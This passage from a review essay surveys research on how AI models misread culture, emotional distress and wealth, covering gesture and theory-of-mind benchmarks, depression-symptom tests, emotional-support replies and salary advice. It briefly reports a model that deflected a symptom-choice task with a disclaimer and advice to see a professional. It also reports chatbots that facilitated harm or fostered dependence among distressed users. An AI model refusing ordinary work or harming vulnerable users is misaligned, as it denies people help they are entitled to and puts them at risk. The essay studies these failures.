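The prompts named the country where the gesture would be used, so the systems either lacked the local information or failed to use it. GPT-4o's results hint at the second explanation. It approved the American gesture in 83% of cases when the question mentioned the friendly purpose. But when Yerukola and colleagues asked directly how offensive such gestures were, it correctly flagged as offensive 87% of a selection that were harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere.

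This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because GPT-4o also called most of the same gestures offensive in the United States, where they are fine. It seems to have leaned towards judging gestures offensive whenever a question raised the possibility of offence, and towards judging them acceptable whenever a question mentioned good luck. An assistant that does this might warn users about harmless gestures and also recommend insulting ones.

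The error rates cover only cases that the researchers chose because the American gesture would offend, so they do not mean that DALL-E 3 would draw something offensive in 84% of all countries. The rates can also overstate how well a system does, because suggesting a meaningless gesture does not count as an error. Gemma-2B had the lowest error rate of the language models, but when asked about offensiveness it labeled almost every gesture offensive, including 99% of the harmless ones, so it had probably learned little about gestures.

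The standard for offence was also deliberately cautious. A gesture counted as offensive if three of the five judges found it at least rude or one found it hateful. The judges came from the same region as the country but not always from the country itself, so a Thai or Filipino judge might have assessed a gesture in Vietnam. Some of the "errors" might therefore have bothered few people in the country concerned.

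### What other people believe

An observer often has to work out what a person knew to understand why that person acted. Psychologists call the ability to infer beliefs, desires and intentions theory of mind. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief predicts that she will look in the basket.

*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 15,115 questions about stories and dialogues of this kind in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Some questions were about the facts of a story, and others were about what the characters believed, wanted or intended. One set used conversations in which some people miss part of the discussion. On this set, the models answered factual questions well in every language, but most did much worse on questions about beliefs, and their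 answers to the same question often differed between languages.

The models did not always score highest in English. DeepSeek R1 answered 84% of the belief questions correctly in Chinese and 76% in English. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Japanese than in Chinese. Llama 3.3-70B scored 59% in English and 42% in Japanese. The gap between factual and belief questions makes it unlikely that the models simply failed to understand the text.

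These results show that inferences about other minds can depend on language, but reveal little about culture. Chan and colleagues translated the same English material into every language and replaced names such as Sally with "Person 1" to avoid bias. That made the comparison fairer but removed cues to where the characters came from. Unlike the meaning of the taxi driver's offer, whether Sally knows that somebody moved her marble does not depend on local custom.

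In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) tried to include culture by using 394 photographs of social scenes, some showing rituals and traditional clothing from many countries. They wrote 5,095 multiple-choice questions about what people in the pictures felt, believed or meant. The best of ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 93.9% correctly, compared with 98.3% for people on a sample. Questions about false beliefs were the hardest, with model scores ranging from 19% to 83%.

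The high scores mean much less because the newer models did almost as well without the photographs. On one set of images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.7% with the picture and 94.6% without it, while an older model from the same family fell from 61% to 40%. Al Nazi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they had removed questions that portrayed people in undignified or stereotyped ways. The correct answer was therefore usually the most flattering one, and a model could find it by always choosing the answer that showed people in the best light.

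Assuming the best of people is a reasonable habit in an assistant, and it would have helped the guest who took the Iranian host for a bully. But a model can assume the best without reading a particular person correctly. A model with this habit would do badly when someone really is being sarcastic or contemptuous, and this benchmark contains few such cases.

### From scripted scenarios to real conversations

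Models could perform better or worse in real conversations than in scripted tests. The taarof and gesture tests specified the country involved, which real users often leave out, as they do other things that seem obvious to them. But many users write in their own language, which greatly improved the taarof scores. An Iranian who writes in Persian might therefore get a much better answer than one who writes in English, or than a tourist in Tehran.

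The taarof scenarios also end after a single reply, whereas real taarof takes several turns. A passenger who wrongly accepts a free ride may realize the mistake from the driver's face. A passenger who insists on paying learns that the offer may be sincere when the driver refuses a second and third time. A model could use such evidence too, but the benchmark does not test whether it would. It is also unclear whether users would correct a misreading, since someone who considers it rude to contradict others may accept an unhelpful answer and leave.

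In the experiment the model plays the passenger, but an assistant is more likely to advise one. A user who asks whether they should have paid after the driver said the ride was free has already noticed that something might be wrong. Explaining the rule is probably easier than following it unprompted. Low scores in role-play may therefore exaggerate how often an assistant would give bad advice about taarof, while still being a fair warning for translation or negotiation, where the model has to recognize the ritual by itself.

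The exact percentages are the least likely part of these results to carry over, because the researchers chose difficult cases and most of the models date from 2023 to 2025. Comparisons that change only one thing are more useful. If a model replies differently to the same scenario in Persian, or explains the same failure differently when the person is German, it is responding to language or nationality, and it could do so in a conversation too. Measuring how often this leads to a misreading would require real exchanges in which people later explained what they had meant, and none of these experiments used any.

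## Experiments on reading distress and emotion

A depressed person may tell an assistant that they feel hopeless, or that they have had headaches for weeks and can't sleep. Which of these they mention depends partly on what people around them consider worth telling a doctor or a stranger. A model that associates depression with talking about feelings may treat the headaches and insomnia as purely physical problems.

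### Bodily and emotional symptoms of depression

For decades, surveys found very little depression in China. In one from 1993, only 16 of 19,223 people reported ever having had a mood disorder. Ryder, Yang and Heine discuss a common explanation in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress*, that Chinese patients describe distress mainly through bodily symptoms. In 1980, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman interviewed 100 patients in Hunan whose doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia, or "weakness of nerves", a condition with symptoms including fatigue, pain and poor sleep. Kleinman concluded that 87 of them had depression by American criteria. Yet 90% complained of headaches and 78% of insomnia, and only 9% gave depressed mood as a main complaint.

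Kleinman had no Western patients to compare them with. Two later studies did, and Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, summarize their results:

| How researchers asked | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name one main complaint | Malaysian Chinese and Euro-Australian | 60% and 13% named a bodily symptom |
| Structured interview | Chinese and Euro-Canadian | Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms |
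| Unstructured interview | The same | Chinese patients reported more, but the gap shrank markedly after allowing for demographic differences |
| Questionnaire | The same | No difference in bodily symptoms |

The contrast is one of degree. Both groups in the first study reported bodily and emotional symptoms on a questionnaire. A study of 1,146 patients in 14 countries found a similar balance of bodily and emotional symptoms in every country. Patients differed in which symptoms they emphasized when they sought help, and those at walk-in clinics were more likely to report bodily ones than those seeing their regular doctor. A person typing to a chatbot is a little like a walk-in patient, though some people may be franker with a machine.

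Individual symptoms do not all follow the pattern either. Dere and colleagues compared 175 Chinese and 107 Euro-Canadian outpatients, and found that the Chinese patients volunteered depressed mood about as often as the Canadians. The Canadians reported more symptoms from a group of bodily symptoms that includes oversleeping and weight gain. In *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion*, mainland Chinese participants describing an episode of illness used emotion words far more than bodily ones (49% against 18%).

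Both comparisons with Western patients found a stronger and more consistent difference in emotional symptoms than in bodily ones, so the Western habit of emphasizing emotional symptoms may be the more distinctive one. If so, a model trained on Western text could be wrong about distress in many societies besides China.

The same bodily complaint can be evidence for depression in one group and against it in another. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that 10% of users who write about feeling unwell are depressed, and that 30% of the others mention a bodily complaint first. If depressed users do this as often as the Malaysian Chinese patients did, mentioning a bodily complaint first raises the probability of depression from 10% to 18%. If they do it only as often as the Euro-Australian patients, it lowers the probability to 5%. Psychiatric patients may not describe themselves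 as chatbot users do.

### Choosing symptoms for a depressed person

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West*, tested whether models reproduce the clinical contrast. They told each model that it was a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, then had it choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five bodily and nine psychological. In half of the settings, they also told it to think carefully about its cultural background. They repeated each prompt 100 times.

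The analysis covers GPT-4o and four much smaller models. A sixth model, MentaLLaMA, had extra training on mental health data but gave no usable answers. For example, it responded that the list was not exhaustive and advised consulting a professional.

The English tests covered 30 settings, combining five models, three limits on how many symptoms a model could choose, and two kinds of instruction. Models matched the clinical pattern in only three settings, choosing more bodily symptoms for the Asian personas than for the Western ones. In all three, the model could choose only one symptom.

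That count probably makes the models look worse than they are. The clinical contrast is clearest when patients name a single main complaint, and the Chinese and Euro-Canadian patients did not differ in bodily symptoms on a questionnaire. So a small difference may be realistic when a model can choose three or five symptoms. The 14 symptoms on the list also came from the main American diagnostic manual and did not include headache, dizziness or pain, which were among the most common complaints of Kleinman's patients.

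When Sakai and colleagues told the models to consider culture, the answers were erratic even with a single choice. Choosing at random would give 36%.

| How often the chosen symptom was bodily | Western personas, in English | Asian personas, in English | Asian personas, in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 73% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 82% | 50% |
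| Gemma 7B | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1, small version | 5% | 3% | 17% |

GPT-4o's large gap in English is in the direction clinicians would expect. Without the instruction to consider culture, the gap nearly disappeared (67% for Western personas and 64% for Asian ones). GPT-4o apparently had some relevant knowledge that it did not use when the prompt only named a nationality.

Switching to Japanese, Chinese or Hindi for the Asian personas brought the answers closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 settings. It helped the DeepSeek model in all six of its settings and GPT-4o in none.

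The models mostly chose the same few symptoms for everyone. Averaged over the English settings, they chose fatigue 62% of the time and depressed mood 59%, but sleep problems only 15% and suicidal thoughts almost never. Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress answers about suicidal thoughts. When the researchers left out the nationality, the answers were about equally close to those for Western and Asian personas. This looks more like a compressed range of answers than an American default, especially as one of the two most often chosen symptoms is bodily and the other emotional.

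The researchers also reversed the task by giving models a symptom and asking which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. In English, the models' answers matched the clinical pattern in only 4 of 40 settings. In 31, the model favoured the same nationality for both kinds of symptom. In the local languages, models favoured the Asian nationality for both kinds in 27 of 40 settings, as if they associated depression in general with Asian people.

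These experiments don't directly test whether a model would notice that a user is depressed. To choose symptoms for a persona, a model starts from a diagnosis and predicts what the person would report. An assistant has to infer depression from what the user reports, often without knowing the user's nationality. A model that always chooses fatigue for a depressed persona might still recognize depression in someone who describes headaches and insomnia, and a model that knows the clinical pattern might miss it. Most of the results also come from small models, and even GPT-4o dates from 2024.

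### Expressing and recognizing emotions

Research on emotion more generally has a similar history. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, concluded that the GPT models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reflected Western norms of emotion even when prompted in other languages. In one example, they asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home. When the prompt was in English and told GPT-4 that it lived in Japan, it answered that it would feel nervous but determined. When the prompt was in Japanese, it described a fun and exciting way to deepen the friendship, which an annotator judged culturally inappropriate. The Japanese verb used for "confront" can also mean facing an opponent in a contest, so GPT-4 may have misunderstood the situation rather than the culture.

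More recent work compares models with people in greater detail. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, connect people to each other, while others, such as pride and anger, assert the individual. Latin Americans said they would express the connecting emotions more strongly than the asserting ones, and European Americans said the reverse.

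The researchers gave the same questions to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and told them to answer as a European American, a Mexican or a Chilean. All six expressed the connecting emotions more strongly for every group. This matched the human pattern for Latin Americans but not for European Americans, the group that the models' training text probably covers best. When the researchers made the models choose between pairs of emotions, only Gemini switched to the human pattern for European Americans.

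Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this may come from training that rewards models for being warm and agreeable. If so, the models were applying a chatbot's manners to everybody rather than American conventions. Their answers also varied too little. For the European American persona, the models' ratings were about as varied as if they had used 2.8 of the scale's six points equally, compared with 4.9 for real people.

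The Mexican and Chilean personas answered in Spanish, as the human participants had. Switching them to English improved the overall match for all six models but did not correct the error about European Americans. With taarof, by contrast, models did much better in Persian. Together with the mixed results on depression symptoms, these findings suggest that using a person's own language does not reliably help a model read that person correctly.

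These experiments ask a model to express emotions as a member of a group. Reading an emotion involves two people, the one who feels it and the one who interprets it, and they may come from different places. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) varied their countries separately. It used 5,250 short accounts that students in 15 countries wrote in the 1990s about times when they felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Six models had to identify the emotion in each account while answering as a person from each of the 15 countries.

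The writer's country affected accuracy much more than the nationality the model was told to adopt. Averaged over writers, GPT-4o's accuracy was between 72% and 75% for every adopted nationality. Averaged over adopted nationalities, it ranged from 62% for accounts from China to 80% for those from Austria and Malawi. Matching the adopted nationality to the writer's country helped only sometimes. GPT-4o correctly identified 67% of the emotions in Chinese accounts when answering as a Chinese person, five points above its average for those accounts. But Mistral 7B did slightly worse on them when answering as a Chinese person than as a Brazilian.

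Turdubaeva and Lee link such gaps to Western training data, but GPT-4o was not consistently better on accounts from Western countries. It did better on accounts from Malawi, Honduras and India than on those from the United States, and Sweden was among the hardest countries. All the accounts were in English, but many had been translated, so differences in translation could explain some of the variation, as could differences in how much detail students gave.

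Some accounts also contain too little information for anyone to be sure which emotion the writer felt. One reads only "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", which could describe anger, sadness or guilt. The models often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, and they frequently mistook other negative emotions for sadness. Such a model might comfort a person who is angry about an injustice when they wanted help with a complaint.

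### Advice that does not fit

Even a model that correctly recognizes distress can give unsuitable advice. Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, give two examples of possible harm. Advising someone to cut ties with their family for their own happiness may seem immoral where duty to family carries great weight. Bluntly telling someone to seek therapy may add to their shame where mental illness is heavily stigmatized. The researchers did not measure how often models give such advice.

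They did measure how well models' replies took account of culture. They collected 462 Reddit posts by distressed people from Arab, Chinese, German and Jewish backgrounds. One was by a 17-year-old from Sudan who wanted to control his anger but ruled out therapy because of the stigma, and wondered about boxing. Annotators from each background marked the passages that revealed something about the writer's culture. Three small models then replied to the posts, and another model, o3-mini, scored the replies from 1 to 5:

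| Instructions to Aya Expanse 8B | Emotional support | Cultural awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 4.58 | 3.37 |
| Reply as someone from the writer's culture | 4.58 | 3.51 |
| The same, with counselling guidelines and the annotators' notes | 4.85 | 4.16 |

Telling the model to adopt the writer's culture helped only a little, and the other two models also did better when given more than this role-play instruction. The replies could evidently sound kind without showing much understanding of the person's situation. The best result depended on notes from people who knew the culture, and an assistant would not normally have such notes.

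Replies may also score higher for cultural awareness simply because they mention culture explicitly. That could explain why replies to German posts scored lowest, at 2.54 with the basic instructions, even though German culture is well known. A reply can help a German user without mentioning Germany, and one that dwells on Arab masculinity may not help the Sudanese teenager.

Two psychologists compared the culturally adapted replies with the top-voted human replies on Reddit. They agreed that the models' replies did not cause or worsen distress in 80% of cases, compared with 28% for the human replies. Hurried comments from strangers are a low standard, but they are one of the alternatives people use. Liu and colleagues tested only single replies, so their results do not show what happens when someone keeps writing and becomes more distressed.

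ThePrint's *AI chatbots can’t handle vulnerability* (2026) describes a longer test, in which Soumya A.K. and Shachi Solanki of the Indian Governance and Policy Project tested three types of chatbot with two invented users whose distress increased over seven days. In the more than 500 interactions they analysed, the chatbots became less safe as the distress increased. Some responses facilitated harm, some offered ineffective crisis resources, and some encouraged the user to depend on the chatbot.

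Soumya A.K. and Solanki concluded that chatbots did not reliably respond appropriately even when they understood the users' language and culture. This resembles the error in which a model has the right information but does not use it. However, ThePrint mentions no comparison with users from another country, and chatbots might fail Americans in the same way as their distress increases. The test is good evidence of a danger to Indian users, who have fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, but it does not show that a cultural misreading caused it.

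### Missed crises and false alarms

An assistant can miss a crisis because a person expresses it in an unfamiliar way, or it can treat ordinary conduct as a sign of illness. Researchers have measured missed and mishandled crises, but not how these failures vary by culture. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm and substance abuse. Several models were generally reliable when users stated the danger openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful responses, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often.

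If people in some societies more often express despair through hints or bodily complaints, this weakness would put them at greater risk. That seems likely, but testing it would require comparing messages from people of different backgrounds who were in equal danger. The survey comparisons give some reason for concern, since models estimated life satisfaction least accurately for the least satisfied people.

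Ryder and colleagues give an example of how the opposite error could arise. A fear of being spied on may be a delusion in someone from a safe, sheltered town, but a reasonable worry in someone living under a totalitarian government. A model that assumes the first setting could advise a frightened dissident to see a psychiatrist.

None of these experiments measured how often models make that kind of mistake. The personas for whom models chose symptoms were all depressed, and the Reddit posts came from people already in distress. The closest evidence is models' tendency to label accounts as sad when people had reported another emotion. Mistral 7B, the most extreme case, recognized 95% of the sad accounts but also labelled many others as sad. However, sadness is not an illness, and the tendency was not specific to one culture.

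The two errors have to be measured together, because a model can avoid one by making more of the other. In the rough calculation above, 60 of 1,000 users would be depressed and mention a bodily complaint first, and another 270 would mention one first without being depressed. A model that suggested treatment for depression to all 330 would miss none of the 60, so it would do very well on a test that included only depressed people. But it would be wrong about the other 270, some of whom might live where such a suggestion is an insult.

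## Guesses about wealth and social position from images, places and conversations

Signs of wealth, like signs of distress, change meaning from one society to another. A motorbike may be the prized possession of a successful family in one country, the ordinary way to get to work in another, and a weekend hobby in a third. An adult who lives with their parents may be short of money in a place where young people usually move out, but rich adults also live with their parents where several generations usually share a home. Having domestic help also means different things in different societies, as in the housekeeper example.

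### Absolute income and rank within a country

A "wealthy" person may have a lot of money by world standards, or just more than most people in their own country. Here is how a motorbike might bear on each, with invented numbers for a poor country (P), a middle-income one (M) and a rich one (R):

| | P | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical monthly income of the richest fifth | $500 | $2,500 | $9,000 |
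| Households in the richest fifth that own a motorbike | 60% | 70% | 8% |
| Other households that own one | 10% | 80% | 4% |
| Chance that an owner is in the richest fifth | 60% | 18% | 33% |

With no other information, a household has a 20% chance of being in the richest fifth in P, M or R. Learning that it owns a motorbike triples that chance in P, lowers it slightly in M and raises it somewhat in R. Yet a motorbike owner in P's richest fifth may live on less than a poor household in R.

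Whether an assistant should estimate a person's economic rank within their country or how much money they have depends on the question. Eligibility for a state benefit usually depends on a national threshold, so rank is a better guide. Whether someone can afford an imported phone depends on how much money they have. Researchers often adjust incomes for local prices, which is sensible for comparing living standards. But because food and rent are cheap in many poor countries and imported phones are not, the adjusted figure can make a phone look more affordable than it is.

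### Photographs of homes

Dollar Street is a collection of 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities in 63 countries. Each photograph is labelled with the household's monthly income, from $27 to $19,671, adjusted for household size and local prices. These figures measure absolute income, so a family's rank in the collection may differ greatly from its rank in its own country.

Researchers have mostly used the photographs to test whether models recognize objects, not whether they can guess how rich the owners are. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested CLIP, an older OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. If the collection had 100 photographs of toilets, they took the 100 pictures that CLIP matched most closely to "toilet" and counted how many of the toilet photographs were among them. Across all objects, CLIP missed 86.5%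 of the photographs from the poorest quarter. It found over 80% of the toilets and wardrobes in the richest quarter, but under 15% of those in the poorest.

Many people would also struggle to match some of the missed photographs to their labels. Those labelled "toilet paper", for example, included grass, leaves and newspaper. CLIP also got some pictures from poor homes right for a bad reason, because it matched "get water" to any scene with a visible lake or puddle. A model that doesn't recognize the things poor households use is unlikely to draw sensible conclusions from them, though this test didn't measure such conclusions.

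A later study, *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024), comes closer to separating income from rank. It added country names to the phrases given to a newer, multilingual model, as in "cutlery from Cameroon". Naming a poor country raised the model's success rate at finding photographs from the poorest homes by 9.7 percentage points, to 31%, but lowered it for the richest homes by 22.5 points, to 22%. The model seems to associate the names of poor countries with poor homes, so it would probably do worst on a rich family's kitchen in such a country.

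Translating the phrases into a widely spoken language of each country did not solve the problem, as the model found fewer of the photographs from lower-income homes in 35 of 39 countries.

Newer models can also describe the people they associate with a setting, so even a correct guess about wealth can lead to a wrong guess about what a person believes. In one example from *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model listed four values connected with authority for a high-income setting, including tradition and respect, and none for a low-income one. In the World Values Survey, however, poorer respondents endorse authority more strongly. The comparison is loose, because the survey questions are about the army, the police and strong leaders, and someone can value tradition without wanting a strong leader.

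### Wealth estimates moved from one African country to another

*Predicting Economic Development using Geolocated Wikipedia Articles* (Sheehan, Meng and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to predict the wealth of communities in Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. For each community, the model received numerical summaries of the ten nearest Wikipedia articles and the distance to each. The communities it judged wealthy tended to be near articles resembling those about schools, hospitals and companies.

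The researchers then applied models trained on one country to another. The version trained on Ghana accounted for 52% of the variation in wealth between places in Tanzania, compared with 64% for the version trained on Tanzania. It often ranked neighbouring regions correctly but got their level of wealth wrong. The locally trained version did best in all five countries, although it had an advantage because some articles appeared in both its training and test data.

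These percentages are squared correlations, which stay the same if every estimate is twice as high as it should be, so they don't measure errors in level. Sheehan and colleagues chose this measure because, they argue, relative wealth is often enough to direct aid within a country. To correct the level, they suggest rescaling the estimates by each country's average income.

Rescaling would work if the same signs marked richer places everywhere. It would not help with the motorbikes, which indicate a higher rank in P and a lower one in M. Some signs seem to carry over between countries less well than others. When the researchers predicted education instead of wealth, a model trained on Nigeria explained 39% of the variation there but only 9–11% in each of the other four countries.

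The wealth figures also rest on the assumption that possessions mean much the same everywhere. Sheehan and colleagues calculated them from survey questions about items such as bicycles and cars, pooling the answers from all the African countries in their data. Pooling makes the figures comparable, but it gives each item a single weight, so a bicycle counts the same wherever its owner lives.

### Stereotyped cues planted in conversations

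Language models usually have to guess a user's social position from what the user mentions. *Reading Between the Prompts*, the study of "high-end" and "budget-friendly" advice, also tested what models infer when users don't state their status. Over six rounds, simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some neutral and others stereotypically associated with high or low status. For example, one supposedly low-status user asked how to answer friends who teased them for being lazy.

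The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence about the user's socioeconomic status and measured which ending it found more probable:

| How often "high" was more probable than "low" | After neutral topics | After high-status topics | After low-status topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 60% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69% | 85% | 23% |

The stereotypes moved Gemma and OLMo in the expected direction. The models' starting points differed too much to all reflect the same picture of a typical user.

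Making a model choose between two words may exaggerate what it assumes, since Llama might choose "low" in that sentence whoever the user is. The researchers therefore also used probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's status from a model's internal activity and can output "no information". The probes never detected the expected status in Llama or OLMo. In Gemma, they detected it in 66% of the high-status conversations and 86% of the low-status ones, but they also detected low status in 77% of the neutral ones.

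A stated income usually outweighed later cues about status. When a user first mentioned a high income and then raised low-status topics, Gemma's probe still indicated high status in 83% of conversations.

The topics were largely stereotypes from the United States, and some, such as being teased for laziness, are hardly evidence of poverty in any country. The experiment shows that small models can pick up American stereotypes about class, but not how they would interpret a sign that has different meanings in the United States and Vietnam.

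Other studies of class have a similar limitation. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) had four models write profiles of people, including their socioeconomic status, from little more than a name or a stated gender, race or age, and compared the results with American figures. A model could match those figures perfectly and still have the wrong prior about a Nigerian's socioeconomic status.

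*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of poorer people's writing through online discussions of poverty and frugality, and of richer people's writing through hobbies such as golf and sailing. Sailing would be a weak sign of privilege in a fishing village. Despite these different sources, the two groups' Reddit posts were almost equally easy to read, at school grade levels of 7.0 and 7.2.

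Bassignana and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5, the opening of each text to continue. The models adapted only slightly to the styles of the poorer and richer writers. When the prompt stated the writer's status, the models exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the real poorer writers and longer words than the richer ones. The stated status seemed to influence the models more than the writing itself did.

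### Real conversations and the advice that follows

Few real conversations cover six stereotyped topics in a row. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added to the end of each a new question whose right answer did not depend on who was asking. In some, the user asked what starting salary to request, giving the job, the city and their qualifications. Other questions were about symptoms, legal rights or eligibility for American benefits.

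The two models tested, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. These gaps were small, with the largest averaging just over $400. The models were also less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, and less likely to advise older people than younger people with the same symptoms to see a doctor.

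The paper's title attributes these changes to how people talk, but people also differ in what they talk about. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They used the same conversations and 26,521 others with people in India and the United States, and tested newer versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

Differences between groups were again small. Where the salary gaps were statistically significant, the two most different groups were $342 apart on average. On the yes-or-no questions, the models changed their answers to at most two questions in 50. But recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and the topic mattered much more than the group:

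| Average gap between Gemma's salary recommendations to two users | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same social group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different social groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Users who had talked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. Discussing luxuries also made a model less likely to tell users that they qualified for benefits, even though the conversation did not affect their eligibility.

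The models were poor at guessing users' characteristics, although they seem to have been guessing who was rich. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to identify users' characteristics from their conversations. It scored 33 out of 100 on education, the same as random guessing. Always naming the most common level would have scored 60. Education is only a rough stand-in for social position, and neither study analysed users' income, so a model might be better at guessing wealth than education.

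Some of the effects are also hard to explain as guesses about wealth. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor. People in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more, so they got this advice more often than people elsewhere with the same symptoms. Medical advice can therefore differ by region without the model inferring where anyone lives.

These results make it less likely that models routinely infer a user's class in detail from one ordinary conversation. They are weaker evidence about long-term use, since an assistant that remembers months of conversations has far more information. All the conversations were in English. The participants were paid, so they may have revealed less about their lives than they would to an assistant they use every day.

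### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of invented students in India and the United States and asked the models to explain mathematics and science problems. The models didn't have to guess the students' income level because each description included it, along with the type of college and other characteristics. The descriptions gave no information about how well the students were doing.

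All four models gave more complex explanations to high-income students than to low-income ones, in both countries. The typical gap was modest. On questions from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged these school grade levels:

| | High-income students | Low-income students |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| United States | 11.2 | 10.6 |

The descriptions gave income as high, middle or low, without an amount. Most readers would take these labels as ranks within the student's own country, so the models did not have to interpret any local sign of wealth. A low label led the models to simplify in both places.

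Three of the four models also gave simpler explanations to Indian students from schools that taught in Hindi or a regional language than to those from English-medium schools. English-medium schooling correlates with family income and caste in India, so the models were responding to a local distinction that American conventions would not have supplied. Some students from Hindi or regional-language schools might find simpler English easier to follow, but the descriptions did not mention how good their English was. Caste itself, and race in the United States, mostly made no significant difference.

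The gap was much larger in an extreme example about an electrical circuit. Qwen's explanation for a high-income student at one of India's elite institutes of technology scored 18.7, and its explanation for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area at a state college scored 8.4. The researchers had limited the length of the answers, and so much of the simpler one covered basic concepts that it was cut off before the solution.

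Gupta and colleagues calculated grade level with formulas based largely on the length of words and sentences, so a higher grade level doesn't mean a better explanation. In the circuit example, the wealthier student's explanation is harder to read, but its physics is no better. Both explanations subtract the lamp's voltage from the supply voltage to get the capacitor's, which doesn't work with alternating current.

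The set-up may also exaggerate the problem, because the model had to tailor its explanation to a student and was given only social facts to work with. A tutor who had seen the student's previous answers would have better information. But schools may well give a tutoring system this kind of profile, and two students at the same elite institute have both passed its entrance exam, regardless of what their parents earn.

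### Wrong guesses and wrong uses

If an assistant mistakes a middle-income user with a motorbike for a rich one and recommends an expensive phone, learning the user's real income should correct the advice. Recommending a lower salary to an applicant because they seem poor is a different mistake. Pay for a job should not depend on an applicant's savings, so the advice is wrong even if the applicant really is poor, and telling the assistant the true income could make it worse. The student profiles show this second mistake most clearly, because the models were given the income and used it where there was little reason to.

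It is sometimes reasonable to use an accurate guess about someone's income. Someone on a low income who asks for help choosing a phone probably wants a cheap one. It depends on whether income is relevant to the question, which can also vary between countries. For example, income may affect whether a patient can afford to see a doctor in one country but make no difference in another where care is free.

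The effects of conversation topics may be neither kind of mistake. Talk of luxury hotels could push a salary recommendation up directly, as an irrelevant high number might, without the model inferring anything about the user.

Researchers could tell these apart by asking the same question with and without the user's true income. If stating the income removes the effect of the motorbike or the hotel, the model had probably guessed the user's income wrongly. If the effect remains, the topic is influencing the answer in some other way. If rich and poor users get different answers to a question where income should not matter, the model is misusing the income information.

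### The same sign in different countries

None of these studies gave a model one sign of wealth and changed only the country, and there may be no published experiment that does. A fairly simple experiment could use several signs, such as a motorbike, domestic help and living with parents, and a dozen countries with good household surveys. Researchers would ask a model how likely a person is to be in the richest fifth of their country, first naming only the country and then adding the sign. They would also ask for the person's income in dollars, since a model might get the rank right and the amount wrong, or the reverse.

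The sign should multiply the odds of being in the richest fifth by the share of that fifth who have the item divided by the share of everyone else who do, both taken from the survey. For the invented motorbikes, this ratio is 6 in P, about 0.9 in M and 2 in R. A model that applied R's conventions everywhere would give 2 in all three countries. A model that understated the differences between countries, as models did with the link between income and life satisfaction, would give ratios that were too close together.

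Giving the model only a cultural cue, such as a local phone number, instead of naming the country would show whether it infers the cultural background and adjusts its estimate.

Researchers would have to rank households by income or spending, because many wealth indexes count possessions, and an index that includes motorbikes automatically makes their owners look richer. They would also have to consider that people who mention a possession to an assistant may differ from owners in general. Where almost every family owns a motorbike, for example, a user may mention theirs only because it has broken down.

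## What models assume when no country is named

To find out which country a model assumes, researchers ask a question whose answer depends on the country, without naming one, and record which country the answer fits. For example, when asked when states were last created, a model that answers 1959 has assumed the United States, and one that answers 1996 has assumed Nigeria. Most of the benchmarks and surveys named the country, so they did not test this.

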